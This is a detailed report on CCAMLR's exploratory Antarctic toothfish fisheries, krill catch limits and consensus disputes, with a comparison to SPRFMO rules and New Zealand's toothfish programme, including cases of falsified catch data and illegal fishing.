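Access may be another reason. Under the present system, any member can notify a vessel each year, and the vessels then compete for a shared catch limit. Eleven members notified 27 vessels for 2024/25, including seven from South Korea and one each from Chile, Japan, Namibia and Spain. A change of status could start a debate about dividing the limit into national shares, perhaps based on past catches. Members with a short fishing record would gain little from that, and those with a long one could not be sure of getting it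 accepted.

Keeping the "exploratory" label is a relatively small disadvantage to members, because they can expand an exploratory fishery as the assessment improves. The Ross Sea fleet already catches more than 3,000 tonnes a year under these rules. A company would gain much more from a higher catch limit than from a new label. But the label makes CCAMLR's categories harder to understand, since it covers both a fishery with more than 4,700 recaptured tags and others for which scientists have almost no data.

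## Antarctic fisheries that produced too little data or false data

The exploratory toothfish fisheries with the least data are off East Antarctica and around the Weddell Sea. CCAMLR opened Subarea 48.6, just east of the Weddell Sea, as a new fishery in 1997, about when the first vessel arrived in the Ross Sea. According to CCAMLR's *Fishery Report 2024* (2025) on the subarea, scientists still had no stock assessment robust enough to set a catch limit there. They also had none for Divisions 58.4.1 and 58.4.2, off the East Antarctic coast, or for Elan Bank (Division 58.4.3a).

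### Why so few tags came back

In 2010 and 2011, vessels in Subarea 48.6 tagged 1,605 Antarctic toothfish and recaptured four. The next season, vessels recaptured 34 toothfish across both species. CCAMLR's *Report of the Working Group on Statistics, Assessments and Modelling* (2013) notes that crews had released 32 of those fish earlier in the same season. Those 32 had had little time to mix with the rest of the stock, so their recaptures were of limited use for estimating its size.

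A few vessels fishing such a large area were likely to recapture few tagged fish. If a stock of 100,000 tonnes is spread over a wide region and vessels catch 300 tonnes a year, they take 0.3% of it. At three tagged fish per tonne caught, they release 900 and should recapture about three of them the next year. If they caught the same 300 tonnes on grounds that held 7,500 tonnes, they would take 4% of the fish there and should recapture about 36 tagged fish, provided the tagged fish stayed.

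Between one and four vessels a year fished in Subarea 48.6. From 2004 to 2008 they never caught more than 163 tonnes, although the catch limit was 910 tonnes for most of that time, so a higher limit would not have helped.

Sea ice often kept vessels from returning to where they had tagged fish. In 2012/13 it caused serious difficulties for the Japanese, Korean and Spanish vessels in Division 58.4.1. The following season, CCAMLR recorded a catch of 101 tonnes there against a limit of 724, and no fishing in Division 58.4.2.

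Assessment models also need the ages of the fish in the catch, but by mid-2013 nobody had determined the age of a single toothfish from Subarea 48.6. One team tried to estimate the stock from catches and catch rates alone, but the results mostly reflected the team's starting assumptions.

### Research plans and research blocks

In 2011 the Scientific Committee concluded that the existing research was unlikely to produce assessments within three to five years. CCAMLR then began requiring multi-year research plans. The 2017 version of measure 21-02 requires such a plan from any member that wants to fish for toothfish in Subarea 48.6 or in Divisions 58.4.1, 58.4.2 or 58.4.3a.

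The research has three phases. In the first, vessels prospect for fish, and the main limit is on the number of lines they set. Scientists then draw research blocks, small areas with high catch rates and, if possible, tagged fish from earlier years. Vessels return to these blocks every year to look for tags, and scientists use the results to estimate the biomass. In the last phase they build a full assessment. Since 2014 vessels in Subarea 48.6 have not been allowed to fish outside the blocks.

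The catch limit for a block must be large enough for crews to recapture, within three to five years, the tags that an assessment needs. The working group thought this would take at least 10 to 20 recaptures in total. When Japan proposed aiming for 25 a year, the group replied that earlier assessments had needed fewer. The catch must also stay below 3 to 4% of the estimated stock, a specific limit that protects small stocks where measure 21-02 is vague.

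A Russian survey of the Weddell Sea (Subarea 48.5) showed how hard it can be to limit the first phase. The subarea was closed to commercial fishing. Petrov, Tatarnikov and Gordeev (2012), in *Plan of research program of the Russian Federation in Subarea 48.5*, argued that it needed a stock assessment and that its similarity to the Ross Sea made it one of the most promising areas for exploratory fishing. They planned to set 50 lines in the first season under a catch limit of 60.6 tonnes. The vessel caught 59.5 tonnes on its first eight lines and had to stop, so it sampled only one part of the area.

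At that rate, 50 lines would have caught about 370 tonnes. The working group suggested shorter lines, spaced further apart. Lines about a sixth as long would have allowed roughly 50 sets within the original limit, at the same catch per hook. Petrov answered that short lines were not technically feasible and asked for a higher limit. He also objected to confining vessels to a block when so little of the Weddell Sea had been studied. Research fishing in the subarea took 229 tonnes the next season.

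In Division 58.4.1, Spain tried the depletion method that had failed with the South Georgia crabs. This time catch rates fell at two locations, and scientists could estimate the number of toothfish at each. But the crew recaptured none of the fish they had tagged during the experiment, which is odd if they were fishing down a closed group. The working group asked for detailed maps to check whether the vessel had instead drifted away from the densest fish. Spain repeated the experiment elsewhere in 2014 but used up its 42-tonne allocation before reaching the 54 tonnes it needed to finish.

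In 2015 five members gave notice that they planned research in the same two East Antarctic divisions. In *Proposed allocation of research catches in Divisions 58.4.1 and 58.4.2*, Welsford, Sarralde-Vizuete and Ichii (2015) proposed giving each member a share of the catch so that they would not race for it.

Research blocks led to more recaptures of tagged fish. In Subarea 48.6, where Japan and South Africa began a joint programme in December 2012, recaptures of Antarctic toothfish rose from 15 in 2013 to 125 in 2022. The programme missed its 2018 deadline for an assessment. In 2024, scientists found that they had been overestimating the ages of the fish, which made their draft model fit the data badly. Genetic and ear-bone studies also indicated that the fish belong to one mixed stock and often move between blocks, so tagged toothfish may be in areas where vessels are not allowed to fish.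 The members involved presented a new four-year plan in 2024.

### How the catch limits change

CCAMLR does not wait for a full assessment before adjusting the limits in research blocks. Each year its scientists make two rough estimates of the biomass in every block that needs advice. The first compares the block with an area that already has an assessment, such as the Ross Sea:

B = Bᵣ × (C/Cᵣ) × (A/Aᵣ)

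Here C is the typical catch per kilometre of line, A is the area of seabed at fishable depths, and the subscript r marks the assessed area. If the assessed area holds 50,000 tonnes, and the block has a twentieth as much fishable seabed and half the catch rate, the block should hold 1,250 tonnes. The method's obvious weakness is that it relies on catch rates.

Scientists base the second estimate on tags, as in the Ross Sea, but they measure the catch in tonnes. They also add 1 to both tag counts, so the formula gives a figure even if crews find no tags. They trust this method only if crews found at least three tags a year in at least two of the last three years.

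The limit then follows from a fixed set of rules, which CCAMLR last revised to deal with blocks where nobody has been fishing:

- If the biomass is declining, the limit falls by 20%. It also falls by 20% if there are too few recaptures and catch rates are declining.
- If the biomass is not declining and there are enough recaptures, the limit is 4% of the tag estimate.
- If there are too few recaptures but catch rates are rising, the limit is 4% of the estimate from catch rates.
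- If nobody fished in the last season, the limit stays the same, for up to five years.

The limit cannot rise or fall by more than 20% in a year, except where a block has only just opened to fishing. The provision for unfished blocks matters mainly in places such as Division 58.4.1, where disagreement between members has halted fishing. The table shows the advice for five blocks in 2025. Blocks with names starting 5842 are in Division 58.4.2, and the others are in Subarea 48.6.

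| Block | Previous limit (tonnes) | Enough recaptures? | Estimated biomass (tonnes) | 4% of biomass (tonnes) | Advised limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5842_1 | 103 | Yes | 11,588 | 464 | 124 |
| 5842_2 | 206 | No | 8,601 | 344 | 165 |
| 486_2 | 148 | Yes | 3,789 | 152 | 152 |
| 486_3 | 42 | No | 2,162 | 86 | 50 |
| 486_5 | 202 | Yes | 86,299 | 3,452 | 242 |

In block 5842_2, crews had found too few tags and catch rates were declining, so the catch limit fell 20%, from 206 tonnes to 165. The neighbouring block had enough tags, and 4% of its estimated biomass was 464 tonnes, but its limit could rise by at most 20%, from 103 tonnes to 124.

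The 20% cap is probably the most valuable part of the rule. The estimate for block 486_5 is larger than the whole Ross Sea spawning stock before fishing began, which is hard to believe. If tagged fish leave a block, crews find fewer tags and the formula's estimate is too high. Without the cap, the block's limit would have jumped from 202 tonnes to 3,452. Reaching that limit under the cap would take 16 annual increases, which gives scientists time to find the error. CCAMLR explained the cap in 2020 as a way to make planning more stable, but it also protects the fish.

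The rule is less cautious for block 486_3, where the advised limit rose by 20% although crews had not found enough tags. Under the principle behind measure 21-02, the limit should stay the same until they do. The increase is only 8 tonnes, but a limit that rises by 20% every year doubles in four years.

### The Insung vessels

Some of the data from these fisheries were false. In the best-documented case, three South Korean longliners reported surprisingly high catch rates in Subarea 48.6 and the East Antarctic divisions: *Insung No. 22* in 2008/09, *Insung No. 2* in 2009/10 and *Insung No. 7* in 2010/11.

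The Scientific Committee discussed the figures in 2012, and South Korea held a workshop on them in May 2013. Participants found that catches per hook, per length of line and per hour of hauling all followed the same pattern within each trip, so the choice of measure could not explain the pattern. The gear and bait had not changed during the trips either. A skilled captain might catch more than a rival, but his skill was unlikely to change much during a trip. The working group therefore focused more on how catch rates varied over a trip than on how high they were.

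At first Korea's scientists offered innocent explanations. Yeon, who presented the workshop's report, pointed out that some other vessels had recorded even higher catch rates and that experienced crews tend to catch more. A Russian paper argued that further analysis was not appropriate, because nobody had adjusted the rates for differences between vessels. Russia's delegate also asked what should count as "anomalously high", which was a fair question because CCAMLR had no threshold, but the variation within trips still needed an explanation.

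The Korean government then investigated and reported to CCAMLR in September 2014. Its delegation told the annual meeting that all three vessels had fished illegally, according to a Fairfax Media article reposted by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishworkers. The vessels' catch documents and movement records had been falsified. Korea said that it had banned the company's toothfish vessels from the Antarctic, that the company faced fines, and that *Insung No. 7* had been scrapped.

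In October 2014 the Scientific Committee recommended that CCAMLR quarantine the vessels' data. Scientists would leave the data out of all future analyses, and anyone who wanted to see them would have to request them specifically. The committee made this recommendation about five years after the first suspect season ended and two years after it discussed the catch rates. It also quarantined data from another vessel, *Paloma V*, for the 2006/07 season.

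The quarantine removed about 316 tonnes of toothfish from the record for Subarea 48.6, or 30% of everything vessels had reported there between 2009 and 2011. False catch reports can badly distort estimates of stock size based on tags. CCAMLR now trusts only 93 of the 266 tonnes of Antarctic toothfish that vessels reported in 2009. If crews found tags only in the genuine catch, using the full figure would have made the stock look almost three times as large as it was.

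After data are quarantined, scientists still don't know where the missing fish were caught. If a vessel caught them in another area, the stock there is smaller than the records for that area suggest. The Scientific Committee hoped satellite tracking data could help locate the catches, and it asked CCAMLR's secretariat to routinely compare vessels' reported positions with their tracks. It also admitted that in 2013 its scientists had reviewed the Insung data without considering whether the fishing had broken any rules.

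The required scientific observers should have made it hard to invent data. Observers were on board for all three trips, but only a statistical anomaly exposed the problem. Those on the Insung vessels came from Russia, and Britain told the 2014 meeting that there was "no other option than to assume the observers on board were complicit". The article reports no finding against any individual observer.

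The Scientific Committee called Korea's investigation a good template for others, but it worked because Korea was willing to find against its own vessels. Russia instead disputed the evidence when New Zealand accused the Russian vessel *Palmer* over its position near the Ross Sea. Dialogue Earth's *Controversy over Russian vessel in Antarctica reveals CCAMLR shortcomings* reports that Russia said New Zealand's photographs showed signs of editing and that only "neutral evidence" was acceptable. CCAMLR did not list the vessel as illegal, and it could fish as normal in 2020/21.

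After the Korean workshop, the working group agreed that all unusually high catch rates in CCAMLR's fisheries should be investigated. The Weddell Sea survey probably deserved a check under this standard. Its lines caught an average of more than 7 tonnes each, compared with less than half a tonne in New Zealand's survey of the Ross Sea shelf, although the New Zealand survey targets young fish and the lines may have differed in length. The group did not question the Weddell Sea figures when it reviewed them at the same meeting.

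### Illegal fishing on BANZARE Bank

On BANZARE Bank, an area of raised seabed in Division 58.4.3b, unlicensed vessels took most of the fish. CCAMLR's *Fishery Report 2024* (2025) on the division gives catch figures for both toothfish species. The reported catch for 2007 leaves out 38 tonnes recorded in quarantined data from *Paloma V*.

| Season | Catch limit (tonnes) | Reported catch (tonnes) | Estimated illegal catch (tonnes) |
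|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 300 | 297 | 1,015 |
| 2006 | 300 | 360 | 1,903 |
| 2007 | 300 | 212 | 3,226 |
| 2008 | 200 | 141 | 360 |
| 2009 | 120 | 104 | 610 |
| 2010 | 0 | 14 | 171 |

Over these six seasons illegal vessels took an estimated 7,285 tonnes, more than six times the legal catch. If CCAMLR had set the 300-tonne limit by today's rule, at 4% of the stock, the stock would have been 7,500 tonnes, only slightly more than the illegal catch. Observers counted 14 known illegal vessels there in 2007, compared with four licensed ones.

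Australia surveyed the bank in May 2008 with lines set at random. Catch rates were much lower than commercial vessels had reported, and the survey concluded that the preferred southern grounds were depleted and that there were very few fish elsewhere. CCAMLR blamed both the illegal fleet and intensive fishing in small areas by licensed vessels, which had exceeded their limit in 2006.

The damage may extend beyond the bank. The survey found only large toothfish on the preferred grounds, mostly males and probably spawning. At the time, scientists knew of no other spawning ground for the species off East Antarctica. They thought the fish had probably grown up along the Antarctic coast, so fishing out the bank could reduce the number of young fish in waters where the legal catch was small.

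CCAMLR set the commercial limit at zero from 2010, and nobody has fished the bank legally since 2012. By then, vessels had tagged 1,198 Antarctic toothfish there and recaptured only 10. As with orange roughy, the closure ended the supply of data, and scientists don't know how far the stock has recovered.

Illegal fishing also makes tag estimates too high. Suppose an illegal fleet removes half the fish from an area, including half the tagged ones, and never reports the tags. Scientists still count all the tagged fish as alive. Legal crews find the same proportion of tags in their catch as before, because the fleet took tagged and untagged fish alike. The formula then gives the size of the stock before the illegal fishing, and scientists can't detect the loss until catch rates fall. They can correct for this only if they know roughly how much the illegal fleet took, and CCAMLR stopped publishing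 estimates of the illegal catch in 2011 because of problems with the method.

There is evidence that illegal vessels were later active in Subarea 48.6 every year from 2013 to 2016. They used gillnets, which hang upright in the water. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing* reports that these nets take large amounts of by-catch and can keep killing after crews lose or discard them.

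### Data, deterrence and commercial fishing

Critics say that exploratory status can shelter commercial fishing that teaches scientists little. The record from Subarea 48.6 supports this for the years before research blocks were introduced. Up to 2011, vessels there reported 763 tonnes of Antarctic toothfish catch that CCAMLR still considers reliable, and they recaptured six tagged fish. From 2012 to 2024, they caught 4,524 tonnes and recaptured 798 tagged fish. The catch per recaptured tag fell from about 127 tonnes to less than 6. Part of the improvement came from a higher tagging rate and more tagged fish in the sea, but the research design clearly mattered too, and vessels could have fished this way much earlier.

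The other defence is that legal vessels deter illegal ones. BANZARE Bank is poor evidence for this, because illegal fishing there tripled between 2005 and 2007 while four licensed vessels were working each season. Illegal fishing fell in 2008, but by then few fish were left. Legal crews can still help by reporting what they notice. In 2012/13, catch rates in Division 58.4.2 were too low for the Japanese vessel *Shinsei Maru No. 3* to finish its research, possibly because an illegal vessel had depleted the area. Patrols and satellite tracking could provide some of the same information without catching any toothfish.

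The Insung case suggests another problem with the deterrence argument. A dishonest company with a licence for a remote exploratory fishery can report fish caught elsewhere as legal catch from that fishery. Few other vessels are nearby to contradict its reports, and scientists know too little about the stock to rule out most catch rates. Independent checks on position and catch are therefore most important in the fisheries with the least data.

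The research-block fisheries seem worth continuing where tags are coming back, since the catches are small and no other source of data is likely to replace them. But a plan that misses its target date should have to be justified again from the beginning. In 2014, for example, the Scientific Committee expected a robust assessment at Elan Bank in the near future, but ten years later there was still none.

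## What happens when Antarctic fishing states cannot agree

Even a well-designed research plan produces no data if CCAMLR's members do not agree to start it. In practice, one objection is enough to block a measure, although Australia told CCAMLR's October 2025 meeting that consensus "is about moving together, not a right of veto". The effect on the fishery then depends on the default, the rule that applies if members decide nothing. An objection can close a fishery, keep an old limit in force, end a limit, or leave one state to set its own.

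Members currently disagree over toothfish in Division 58.4.1, krill in the Atlantic part of the Southern Ocean, and toothfish at South Georgia. Only the first fishery is exploratory. The other two are established, so the rules for exploratory fisheries don't apply to them. They are useful for comparison because the same members decide on them in the same way, but with different defaults when they cannot agree.

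### Toothfish in Division 58.4.1

Australia, France, Japan, South Korea and Spain want to study toothfish in Division 58.4.1, off East Antarctica, by fishing in its research blocks and tagging part of the catch. CCAMLR members have failed to agree on this research since 2018, and no vessel has legally fished there since. In 2025 Russia was the only member to oppose the plan in the Scientific Committee.

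Russia's main objection is that the vessels use different types of longline. Suppose one vessel catches 100 kg of toothfish per kilometre of line and another, with different gear on a different ground, catches 150 kg. Scientists can't tell whether the second ground holds more fish or the second gear catches more of them. Tagging has a similar problem, because if one type of gear injures more fish, fewer of its tagged fish will survive to be recaptured.

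Russia wants every vessel to use the same gear. According to Fishnews, it insisted in October 2026 on a stratified random design, in which scientists divide the fishing ground into zones, such as depth bands, and choose fishing positions at random within each. It also wanted the areas where vessels tag fish to overlap.

The five countries answer that scientists can calibrate the gear instead. If both vessels fish the same ground and still catch 100 and 150 kg per kilometre, scientists can divide the second vessel's catch rates by 1.5 wherever it fishes. The countries added such an experiment to their plan after a working group recommended one in 2024. Their 2022 plan had already adopted random positions within depth bands, according to CCAMLR's report on the fishery, which meets at least part of Russia's demand about the design.

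The two sides also disagree about a phrase in the reporting form for research plans, which asks for details of the "calibration/standardisation of sampling gear". Russia argues that a plan needs both calibration and standardisation, but the secretariat told the 2025 meeting that the slash meant "or".

Russia's scientific concern is legitimate. Kasatkina, who argued its case in the Scientific Committee, said that vessels had tagged 11,235 fish in the division between 2005 and 2018 but recaptured only 57, and that the mixture of gear could explain the low number. The other members replied that the recapture rate was not unusually low and was consistent with a separate estimate of the stock based on catch rates and seabed area. The best way to find out whether Kasatkina is right is to compare the types of gear on the same ground, as the plan proposes. Russia says that scientists have not agreed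 on any evidence that would justify using mixed gear, but its objection prevents them from collecting that evidence in the division.

The five countries could perhaps avoid the objection by using only one type of gear. In the neighbouring Division 58.4.2, vessels from two of them fished under the same plan in 2024/25, both with autolines (machine-baited longlines). But requiring autolines in Division 58.4.1 would probably exclude some of the countries that designed the research, and Russia might still object to how the vessels tagged fish.

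Fishing cannot go ahead during the dispute because, in this division, measure 21-02 requires an agreed research plan as well as an annual catch limit set by the Commission. In October 2025 members agreed on measure 41-11 for the division, but it only confirmed that nobody may fish for toothfish there in 2025/26. The size of the catch limit has made no difference. The limit for 2022/23, for example, was 566 tonnes, and the catch was zero.

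This default protects the fish, though a preliminary assessment in 2022 found that fishing at the time was unlikely to deplete the stock. The main harm is to research, which was starting to produce results when it stopped.

| Season | Catch limit (tonnes) | Antarctic toothfish catch (tonnes) | Fish tagged | Tagged fish recaptured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 724 | 101 | 522 | 6 |
| 2015 | 724 | 122 | 624 | 3 |
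| 2016 | 660 | 400 | 2,003 | 10 |
| 2017 | 660 | 206 | 1,070 | 14 |
| 2018 | 545 | 264 | 1,362 | 27 |

In 2016 vessels caught 40 tonnes of toothfish for every tagged fish they recaptured, and by 2018 they caught about 10 tonnes. Part of the improvement came from having more tagged fish in the sea, but the number of tagged fish has been falling since. If an eighth of them die or lose their tags each year, only about a third of those released in 2018 are still alive and tagged in 2026.

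CCAMLR reports that the missing data strongly affect how well its model can estimate the spawning stock and a safe catch. By 2023 nobody had collected fishing data there for five years, so scientists could no longer use their usual rules for setting limits in research blocks. As the dispute continues, they know less about the stock, and it becomes harder to justify any particular catch if fishing resumes.

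In 2025 Russia added the legal argument that the fishery should count as new again under measure 21-01, because nobody had fished there for more than two seasons. This reading is weak because the measure's two-season test counts only seasons in which vessels fished, so a long closure doesn't make a fishery new. The other members also pointed out that measure 21-02 names the division as an exploratory fishery.

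The ban also has no effect on vessels that ignore CCAMLR. In 2014 illegal vessels took an estimated 792 tonnes from the division, nearly eight times the legal catch. Nobody reported seeing any in 2016, but fewer people are around to notice them now that the area has no licensed crews.

### Krill in the South Atlantic

When members cannot agree on krill, fishing continues but cannot grow past a fixed level. Measure 51-01 sets an overall limit of 5.61 million tonnes a year for Area 48, which includes the Antarctic Peninsula, the South Orkney Islands and South Georgia. Until members agree on how to divide that limit among smaller areas, the measure caps the catch at a "trigger level" of 620,000 tonnes, about 11% of the overall limit.

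The cap is so much lower because even a catch that is small relative to the whole stock can leave too little krill for the animals that feed in one place. If a fleet took 1% of the krill in Area 48 but caught most of it around a few penguin colonies, the penguins there could run out of food. Dividing the catch among small areas would reduce this risk.

CCAMLR introduced the krill catch cap of 620,000 tonnes in 1991 by adding up the highest catches ever reported in each subarea. Because the cap wasn't based on an estimate of how much krill there is, managers could set it without knowing the size of the stock, but they had no scientific reason to think that 620,000 tonnes was safe and 700,000 was not. The cap left room for growth, and the fleet did not reach it until 2025.

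In 2009 members added measure 51-07, which spread the 620,000 tonnes among the four subareas. The limit for Subarea 48.1, around the Antarctic Peninsula, was 155,000 tonnes. Measure 51-07 lapsed in 2024, but the 620,000-tonne cap stayed in force.

The cap has no expiry date, so raising it requires every member's agreement. Measure 51-07, which set limits for each subarea, was due to expire unless every member agreed to renew it. An objection therefore kept the cap in place but ended the subarea limits, even though both were meant to protect the same animals.

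Accounts differ on who was responsible. Bloom and colleagues write that China and Russia blocked the renewal, but Australia and the United States told the 2025 meeting that one member had done so, without naming it. China said that no delegation had asked for the measure to expire and that it expired under its own terms. That is true, but a member that declines to renew such a measure knows it will expire.

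Members disagreed about how far to link fishing and conservation. In 2023 they renewed measure 51-07 and worked towards new krill limits together with a protected area off the Antarctic Peninsula. The Pew Bertarelli Ocean Legacy Project's *Timeline for Krill Conservation Measures Confirmed* (2023) called this a conservation win. A year later the link made agreement harder, because members who wanted to catch more krill rejected the protected area, and its supporters would not accept a higher catch without it.

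China had some scientific support for a higher limit. In 2022 the Scientific Committee considered a limit of 668,101 tonnes for Subarea 48.1 alone, which many members regard as based on the best available science. China saw renewing a limit of 155,000 tonnes as ignoring that work. The United States answered that scientists had adopted the new limits on the understanding that members would also divide the catch between smaller areas. This objection is strong because the loss of measure 51-07 left the catch less divided than before.

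In 2024/25, the first season after measure 51-07 lapsed, vessels caught krill faster than in any earlier season, and CCAMLR closed the fishery on 1 August 2025, four months before the season was due to end. The total catch was 624,917 tonnes, slightly over the cap. Vessels took 359,226 tonnes in Subarea 48.1, more than twice what the measure had allowed there. Sea ice and the movements of the krill may have affected where vessels fished, but the Scientific Committee noted that the increase could not have happened if the measure had still applied.

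Some companies tried to limit their own catch. Chile said its industry left Subarea 48.1 once the catch there reached the old limit of 155,000 tonnes. Other members recalled that an association of krill companies had promised to follow the lapsed limits, but not all of the fleet did. The association replied that its members had kept to their usual fishing pattern and stayed out of voluntary no-fishing zones near penguin colonies. But when vessels share one cap, a company that leaves good fishing grounds early gives up krill that its competitors can then catch.

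The Scientific Committee concluded that the cap alone was "not precautionary" when so much of the catch came from one area. China countered that there was no evidence of ecological harm. The committee accepted that measures of fishing concentration do not directly show the effect on the ecosystem. But one season without visible harm is weak evidence of safety, because seal and penguin populations respond slowly to a shortage of food. Under the precautionary approach, members should not wait for those populations to shrink before acting.

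At the 2025 meeting, many members would have accepted the old measure again, but others considered it a step backwards. The first version of Norway's proposed replacement would have allowed nearly 1.2 million tonnes, with 668,101 tonnes in Subarea 48.1, divided among five smaller units and between summer and winter, and 500,769 tonnes in the other three subareas. Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) described a clash between states that wanted new protected areas and states more focused on krill fishing, though the groups sometimes overlapped, and Norway wanted both.

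Members rejected every option, so the cap stayed. Australia took this as a sign that CCAMLR was working, because members had refused to raise the cap before they had monitoring and limits for smaller areas. The best argument for a cap without an expiry date is that it puts pressure on states that want to expand, since they can't do so until they accept the accompanying safeguards. But disagreement also keeps in place rules that scientists want to update. Off East Antarctica, members could not agree in 2025 to adopt new krill limits based on recent surveys, so the old ones still apply.

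In 2026 the fleet again reached the cap early. The season ended in August, as it had the year before, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on new marine protected areas*, which relays a Mongabay report. In The Ritz Herald's *ASOC Calls on CCAMLR to Adopt Antarctic Peninsula MPA*, the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC) asked members to divide the fishery into smaller areas, improve monitoring and set highly precautionary limits.

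The members met again from 19 to 30 October 2026 without settling any of this. Norway failed to win support for a larger catch, and China and Russia again blocked the protected area off the Antarctic Peninsula. Most accounts come from groups with a stake in the outcome, but they agree on the result for krill. Fishnews, drawing on Russia's fisheries institute, reports that vessels can take the 620,000 tonnes anywhere in Area 48 in 2026/27. ASOC says in The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas* that members adopted no new precautionary krill measures, and that many of them will continue talks on the protected area before the next meeting.

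### Toothfish at South Georgia

CCAMLR used to set a catch limit for Patagonian toothfish in Subarea 48.3, the waters around South Georgia, an island that the United Kingdom administers and Argentina also claims. A member's objection removed that limit, but fishing continued. ASOC (2022) reported that members failed to agree on the fishery at their 2021 meeting, and they failed again in 2025, when the Scientific Committee's report included proposed limits. They did agree on an icefish limit for the subarea at the 2025 meeting, so their disagreement is specific to toothfish.

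Russia wants international longline surveys of the stock so that scientists need not depend on data from fishing vessels, according to Newsinfo. Such surveys could well improve the assessment. But if the existing data are unreliable, a precautionary approach would lower the catch limit, whereas Russia's objection leaves the fishery with no CCAMLR limit.

The legal dispute is over whether states may fish around South Georgia when the Commission has set no catch limit, and it depends on how measure 31-01 is read. The measure, which dates from 1986, requires the Commission to set catch limits or other measures there before each season, as necessary. One reading is that vessels may fish only after the Commission has done this. The other is that the duty falls on the Commission alone, so a state breaks no rule by fishing if the Commission fails to act.

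The United Kingdom maintains that its vessels fish lawfully under its domestic regulations and comply with the Convention. Russia considers the fishing a breach of measure 31-01 and wants CCAMLR to list two British vessels, the *Argos Helena* and the *Nordic Prince*, as illegal. Argentina also calls the fishing illegal. In 2022 the United States National Marine Fisheries Service refused to approve an import of toothfish from the subarea, on the ground that the catch had breached measure 31-01.

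The wording favours the United Kingdom somewhat, because the measure does not expressly ban fishing when there is no limit. But if other states relied on the British reading, a state that wanted to catch more could block the limit and then fish under its own rules. The stricter reading would allow any member to shut down an established fishery, even one for which scientists had recommended a catch. The members who wrote the measure in 1986 could have avoided both problems by providing that the last agreed limit, or some lower one, would apply until they agreed on another.

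Russian news outlets describe the fishery as though their government's reading had prevailed. Fishnews calls it closed, and Newsinfo says that fishing has been banned there since 2023. The British statement to the 2025 meeting contradicts this. CCAMLR has agreed to ban toothfish fishing in Division 58.4.1 but not around South Georgia, where a ban would require the United Kingdom's consent.

The United Kingdom can also block the penalty, because CCAMLR adds a member's vessel to its list of illegal vessels only by consensus. In 2025, members did not agree to list the *Argos Helena* or the *Nordic Prince*. Russia also objected to both vessels' notifications for 2025/26, but the Commission found that the notifications met the formal requirements. The United States' refusal to approve imports has been more of a practical sanction, because it did not require the other members' agreement.

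The fish now depend heavily on what the United Kingdom decides. It can follow the scientists' advice on catches, but no CCAMLR catch limit requires it to. In October 2026 it proposed a limit for 2026/27, and members again failed to agree.

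## Exploratory fishing in the South Pacific and the central Arctic Ocean

CCAMLR's measures set no deadline for a fishery to leave exploratory status. The regional body for the South Pacific limits that status to ten years. In the central Arctic Ocean, nine countries and the European Union barred commercial fishing before anyone had tried it.

### The South Pacific rules

The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) regulates fishing on the high seas north of CCAMLR's waters. Under Article 22 of its founding convention, a fishery that nobody has fished for ten years may open only after SPRFMO's Commission has adopted cautious measures for it. This makes the duty in Article 6(6) of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement a condition for opening such a fishery.

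SPRFMO's *Conservation and Management Measure for the Management of New and Exploratory Fisheries* (2024) defines a fishery as exploratory if no vessel has fished it, or has used the proposed gear there, in the past ten years. Only targeted fishing that the Commission authorised on scientific advice counts, so a fleet can't establish a fishery through illegal or accidental catches. A fishery is also exploratory if SPRFMO's Scientific Committee has not yet given advice on it. The measure lists jack mackerel, jumbo flying squid and certain deep-water species as established, so most other fisheries that a company might start are exploratory by default.

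Much of the procedure resembles CCAMLR's, including the operation plan, the data collection plan, the observers and the ban on fishing when required data are missing. The conditions for becoming an established fishery are also almost the same.

SPRFMO expressly forbids exploratory fishing without the Commission's approval, while CCAMLR's measure for new fisheries only implies this ban. SPRFMO's approval can last three years, whereas CCAMLR sets its limits every year. SPRFMO's catch limit must be precautionary, but it isn't tied to the amount of fish that scientists need for their data, so a company that wants a larger catch doesn't have to show that the research requires it.

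After ten years of exploratory fishing, vessels may continue only if the Commission finds that the fishery meets those conditions and decides to manage it as an established one. If the information is still missing, fishing should stop. This rule is much safer than a deadline after which a fishery may expand regardless. But the rule could also end a research programme that was about to succeed. In CCAMLR's Subarea 48.6, for instance, a ten-year limit might have stopped fishing at about the time research blocks began to produce useful numbers of tagged fish.

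The deadline also gives members who want to keep fishing a reason to accept weak information in the tenth year, and the measure has no numerical standard to prevent this. An apparent drafting error adds to the problem. For the decision on established status, paragraph 28 cites a paragraph about replacement vessels, when it presumably means paragraph 29.

The Commission was due to review the measure in 2026. The current text cites other measures from that year but keeps its 2024 number, which suggests that the review changed little of substance.

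### New Zealand's toothfish fishery

In 2015 New Zealand proposed longline fishing for toothfish near the boundary with CCAMLR's waters, in an area with almost no record of fishing or surveys. SPRFMO approved a limit of 30 tonnes a year for 2016 and 2017. CCAMLR's first limit for the Ross Sea was 66 times as high.

*History and Progress of New Zealand's Exploratory Fishing for Toothfish* (Fenaughty, 2026) reports the results. New Zealand submitted the paper to the Scientific Committee, so it is the proponent's own account.

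| Year | Sets of longlines | Toothfish catch (tonnes) | Fish tagged | Tagged fish recaptured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7 | 29.0 | 104 | 0 |
| 2017 | 12 | about 29 | 90 | 2 |
| 2018 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 35 | 36.5 | 114 | 1 |
| 2020 | 32 | 40.9 | 133 | 5 |
| 2021 | 33 | 24.1 | 76 | 1 |
| 2022 | 31 | 38.7 | 155 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 34.4 | 135 | 2 |
| 2024 | 14 | 32.6 | 122 | not given |
| 2025 (new grounds) | 9 | about 1 | 5 | not given |

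In August 2016 the crew of the *San Aspiring* stopped fishing after seven sets in nine days, when they were close to the limit. The fish were very unevenly spread. Catches per 1,000 hooks were about 2,300 to 2,500 kg of toothfish in one of the two research boxes and only 70 to 100 kg in the other. From 2019 the vessel worked across larger blocks. Most of the catch came from Block N, while another block yielded no Antarctic toothfish despite considerable fishing effort.

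In 2023 contaminated fuel cut the voyage short. The crew made five sets, mostly on the known good ground, and caught nearly as much as they had in 31 sets the year before. Scientists had almost as many fish to measure, but from far fewer places. The catches, at almost 7 tonnes a set, were close to those in Russia's Weddell Sea survey and deserve a similar check. The programme uses electronic monitoring as well as observers, which should make checking easier.

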